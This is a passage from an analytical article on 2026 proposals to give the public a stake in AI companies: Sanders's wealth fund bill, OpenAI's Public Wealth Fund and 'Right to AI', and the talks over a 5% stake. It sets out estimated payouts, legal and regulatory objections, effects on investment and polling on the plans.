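The fund would also need cash, since it would start with only shares and technology companies tend to pay small dividends. If dividends came to 1% a year, a $7 trillion fund would receive $70 billion, a fifth of the planned payout. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to cover the rest, but it specifies no other source of money. Selling shares would gradually reduce the commission's votes, and borrowing would add to the national debt.

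The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed one sponsor and no further action. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* predicted that the current Congress, which ends in January 2027, would not pass it. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

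### OpenAI's fund and its "Right to AI"

OpenAI had proposed a public fund two months earlier, in a policy paper it released on 6 April, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) outlines. The Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. Fortune reported that AI companies would donate shares to start the fund, which could then pay its returns directly to citizens.

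The same paper proposes a "Right to AI". According to The Decoder, OpenAI argues that access to AI is as fundamental to taking part in the economy as literacy or electricity. Governments pay to teach children to read, but most people with a right to an electricity connection still pay for the power they use. A right to AI could therefore mean a free service or only a guaranteed chance to buy one. At the price of a standard subscription, the difference is $240 a year per person.

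OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants. It offered up to $100,000 in cash for each grant and up to $1 million in credits for its models. The paper has no legal force, and OpenAI can change its offer.

### The Trump administration and the 5% talks

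President Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but the government has not set one up. Federal agencies have instead bought or negotiated stakes in individual companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 such deals worth $27 billion. The income goes to the government and is not earmarked for any specific use. Even if all $27 billion went into a fund that paid out 5% annually, each American would get about $4 a year.

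On 5 June Trump said that a government stake in AI companies could be "a partnership with the American public", according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Vice President JD Vance also indicated support that month. Sam Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill, according to Fortune.

The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) said the talks were at an early stage. The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), and no agreement seems to have followed.

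Sanders has described the companies' idea as giving back 5% of their profits, but the reported talks were about 5% of OpenAI's shares. The difference is large because OpenAI is losing money, so a share of its profits would currently pay nothing, while its stock is already worth something.

Fortune reports that a donation would not need a new tax, but that the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares. The administration's earlier deals relied on existing laws. The American Action Forum, a think tank, lists the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act (which subsidises chip factories) and the conversion of government loans into shares.

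### Anthropic, California and Britain

Sanders's bill names OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund, which overstates their agreement. Musk called for "universal high income" through government cheques, which does not require the public to own anything. Anthropic had suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* that Sanders's office published, but suggesting a fund does not imply accepting a compulsory transfer of half the company. The Congressional Research Service presents such funds as one of several options that AI companies have raised, alongside basic income and tax reform.

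California's May order could at most begin a plan of this kind, because a governor cannot create a tax or pay a dividend alone. A state fund would need approval from the legislature or the voters.

Britain launched a £500 million public fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups and reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. That is about £7 for each person in Britain, so even very good returns would pay people little. The Labour MP Liam Byrne wants the public to share more directly in national wealth, but his plan is still a proposal.

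### What each plan would pay

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion together. Fortune put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion in June. The table assumes that Congress spends the whole 5% on cheques, divided equally among 340 million Americans.

| | Value of the fund | Value per person | Yearly payment |
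| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of all large AI companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| The same, if share prices fall by a quarter | $5.25 trillion | $15,400 | $770 |
| 5% of all large AI companies | $700 billion | $2,060 | $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $125 | $6 |

A $20 monthly subscription to an AI assistant costs $240 a year. Sanders's payment would cover that more than four times over, while the payment from OpenAI's donation would cover about nine days. To pay everyone $240 a year, a fund would need about $1.6 trillion, nearly twice the value of OpenAI.

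These figures do not show that a free subscription would be better than a 5% stake. The $20 price does not measure what the service costs to supply or what it is worth to the user. Half of American AI users would have given up all their AI tools for about $11 a month, although others wanted far more. Free subscriptions would also cost someone money every year, while a donated stake could keep paying out without further public spending.

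Even $1,030 would add only about 5% to the earnings of someone who makes $20,000 a year, and it would not come close to replacing her wages if she lost her job to AI.

### Taking shares without paying for them

The U.S. Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, but not when it collects taxes. Sanders's bill calls the transfer an excise tax. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge it in court, where judges would have to decide whether it is in fact a tax.

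If a court required full payment, most of the benefit would disappear. Borrowing $7 trillion at 4% would cost $280 billion a year in interest. That would leave $70 billion of the $350 billion payout, or about $206 a person, and the government would carry the whole risk of a fall in share prices.

Sanders replies that AI companies took people's writing, art and code without permission or payment. That argument fits some of the companies much better than others. A chipmaker, for example, would lose half its shares even if it had never trained a model on such work.

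Many ordinary savers own these shares too. If a saver has $50,000 in an index fund, a quarter of it in AI businesses, the tax would halve the value of that quarter and cost her $6,250, about as much as she would receive in six years of payments. The roughly four in ten Americans who own no shares would gain from the start. The transfer would probably reduce inequality considerably, since a small minority own most shares, but not everyone who lost money would be rich.

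### A regulator that owns the companies

The government already taxes AI companies, investigates them and buys their products. Tad DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that it could not stay neutral if it also owned part of them, Leddy reports. Officials might approve a risky model, or be lenient with a monopoly, because the fund needed the profits.

The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' profits because it taxes them at 21%. Ownership would strengthen that interest. If the government owned half of a company, it would have a claim on half of the 79 cents left after tax from each extra dollar of profit, bringing its total to about 60 cents. With a 5% stake, its total would be about 25 cents. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the problem of regulatory conflicts over the smaller stake, but that stake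 would hardly change the government's financial incentive. Any special treatment would more likely come from a close political relationship.

Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have a reason to make sure these companies never failed. The bill bans using the fund's money for rescues, but Congress could still use other money and would be under great pressure to do so if a crash threatened everybody's payments.

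Because the fund would own half of every competing AI company, a price war between two of them would help their customers but lower the fund's value. Under the bill, the commission may not use its votes to coordinate rivals and must promote fair competition. Those rules would help, but the government would still gain financially from high prices.

### Investment and relocation

Investors in start-ups accept many failures in return for a few large successes. If a $10 million investment has a 10% chance of becoming worth $150 million, its expected value is $15 million. A tax that takes half of every success cuts that to $7.5 million, which is less than the amount invested. New companies would owe the tax as soon as they passed $200 million in AI sales, so investors would expect it from the beginning.

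The threshold would also give companies a reason to limit their AI sales. If a company worth $4 billion raised its AI sales from $199 million to $201 million, its owners could lose $2 billion. French employers kept their workforces below the size at which the law required them to share profits, though sharing would have cost them far less.

Companies already in the fund would find it expensive to raise money by selling new shares. Suppose a company is worth $9 billion, the fund owns half, and new investors put in $1 billion. The company is now worth $10 billion, and the new investors own $1 billion of it. The rule on matching shares keeps the fund's stake at half, so its value rises from $4.5 billion to $5 billion. The older private owners lose $500 million, as their stake falls from $4.5 billion to $4 billion. They might therefore prefer that the company borrow or invest less.

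The bill does more to stop companies from leaving. A company that moved its legal home abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders were the same. This should prevent moves made only on paper, but founders could still start the next AI company in Toronto or London.

Sanders may accept some loss of investment, since he argues that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". But his office suggests that the fund could eventually help pay for health care, education and housing if the companies keep growing fast. A commission that slowed the industry would probably have less money to spend, at least for some years.

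### Political control of the votes

The President would choose the seven commissioners from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

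When one party controls both chambers of Congress, its leaders would write the lists of nominees for all seven seats, although Sanders's office describes the nominees as bipartisan. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House would write those for the other three. They would have to consult senior members of the other party on only five of the seats, and would not have to follow that advice.

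Politicians already seem interested in using public stakes for their own ends. The Trump administration took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel to block certain business decisions. In *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, Mueller (2026) reports that by October 2026 progressives were considering how to use government stakes for their own goals, with the 2028 election in mind. This supports the objection that a fund's priorities would change with each government. Supporters could answer that voters can at least replace a government, whereas they have no say over who runs an AI company today.

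A fund that held non-voting shares would avoid much of this interference, but it would be without the influence Sanders wants. If the public mainly wants income, it could reasonably accept that.

### Dependence on one industry

Sanders's fund would own shares in AI companies and little else. When technology shares fall, Norway's fund can rely partly on property, bonds and ordinary businesses. Sanders's fund would have to sell AI shares to spread its risk in the same way, and each sale would reduce its voting power in those companies.

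Sanders's office says that if share prices fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". That is misleading, because the fund would own half the shares and so bear half the loss. If prices fell by a quarter, it would lose $1.75 trillion. But the government would have paid nothing for the shares, so a crash could not leave the public worse off than if the fund had never existed, unless Congress had come to rely on the payments.

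Such a fund could still provide the insurance against lost wages that Korinek and Lockwood describe, but it would be much less suitable for paying teachers or hospitals, which need the same money every year. Allison Schrager opposes both Vance's and Sanders's versions of federal ownership in *AI might be a great investment — but not for the government* (2026).

### People outside the United States

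Sanders's bill attributes AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence", but its fund would pay only Americans, and its tax would cost foreign shareholders money. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, held technology shares worth roughly $100,000 per Norwegian in June 2026. If a third of that value came from American AI businesses, the tax would cost each Norwegian about $17,000.

Some other countries are creating their own funds. Schena mentions Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as well as Britain. The Chinese government has invested in AI companies for more than a decade. But some countries have no large AI companies to tax, and poor countries have little money to buy shares abroad.

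Access is easier to extend across borders than ownership, because an American company can offer the same free chatbot in Nairobi and New York. But an American "Right to AI" would not require the company to do so, and it could withdraw the service from Kenya at any time.

### What companies could gain

A company that offers the public a stake may want people to share in AI's success and also have commercial reasons for the offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman wants public support, a better relationship with Trump or government contracts.

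OpenAI's other shareholders would not necessarily lose money from a gift of 5% of the company. They would keep 95% of their holdings, so they would break even if the gift raised the company's value by about 5.3%. One large contract or lighter regulation might do that. They would also break even if the gift lowered the chance of a compulsory 50% transfer by ten percentage points. Altman has suggested that other AI companies make similar gifts, which would impose a similar cost on his competitors.

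A "Right to AI" could be even better for OpenAI, because governments might pay for the service. At $20 a month, a subscription for every American would cost $82 billion a year. In Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio criticises a part of OpenAI's paper that asks policymakers to help workers start companies that use AI for administrative work. He calls this a product pitch because it gives no role to the state or federal government.

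Cheap subscriptions could help people even if OpenAI profited from them. But a government should compare OpenAI's prices with those of rivals and open-weight models before paying for everyone's access. It should also value a gift of shares separately from any favours the donor hopes to receive.

### What the polls found

The most quoted poll on the Sanders plan found 69% support. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 and published the results itself in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). It asked about legislation to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". A random half of respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed this, and the rest read that Bernie Sanders had.

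| | "A Senator" (849 people) | Bernie Sanders (841 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

The 69% therefore comes from half the sample, which has a margin of error of about four points. The five-point difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

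Most supporters chose "somewhat support", and the question offered no "don't know" option. In the same survey, 56% said they did not know enough about a dispute over an Anthropic model to have an opinion. Many people probably had no firm view on share transfers either, but had to pick a side.

The wording may also have raised support. Verasight's questionnaire used the word "require", which is milder than the "forced" that TNW suggests affected the answers. The phrase "owned by the American public" probably mattered more. The government would hold the shares in Sanders's fund, yet a CNBC poll listed by Opinion Today (2026) found voters wary of government ownership in companies.

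People seem to like cash at least as much as shares. In a poll by Just Capital, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social record, 65% said everyone should benefit financially from the wealth AI companies create. The first choice in nearly every group was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, according to *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*. The youngest people leaned towards public ownership and retraining. In a separate Verasight survey, described in *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, a tax with a dividend was the most popular item on a list of AI policies. But only 39.9% chose it, even though people could pick several.

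Economists are much less keen on government stakes. According to the Cato Institute, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago polled finance economists about government stakes in companies generally, not in AI companies specifically. Just under 60% agreed that such stakes substantially harm corporate governance, and 3% disagreed. 46% agreed that they measurably harm company performance. Cato calls this a large majority, but the figure reaches 67% only when answers are weighted by the economists' confidence. The Clark Center did not ask whether a fund could still leave most people better off by sharing the profits of companies that perform slightly worse.

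None of these polls can show whether a plan would work or survive in court. Verasight did not tell respondents that the payment would be about $1,000 a year, that their pensions might lose value, or that investment might fall. It also did not ask whether they would rather have a stake in AI companies or free use of the companies' products.
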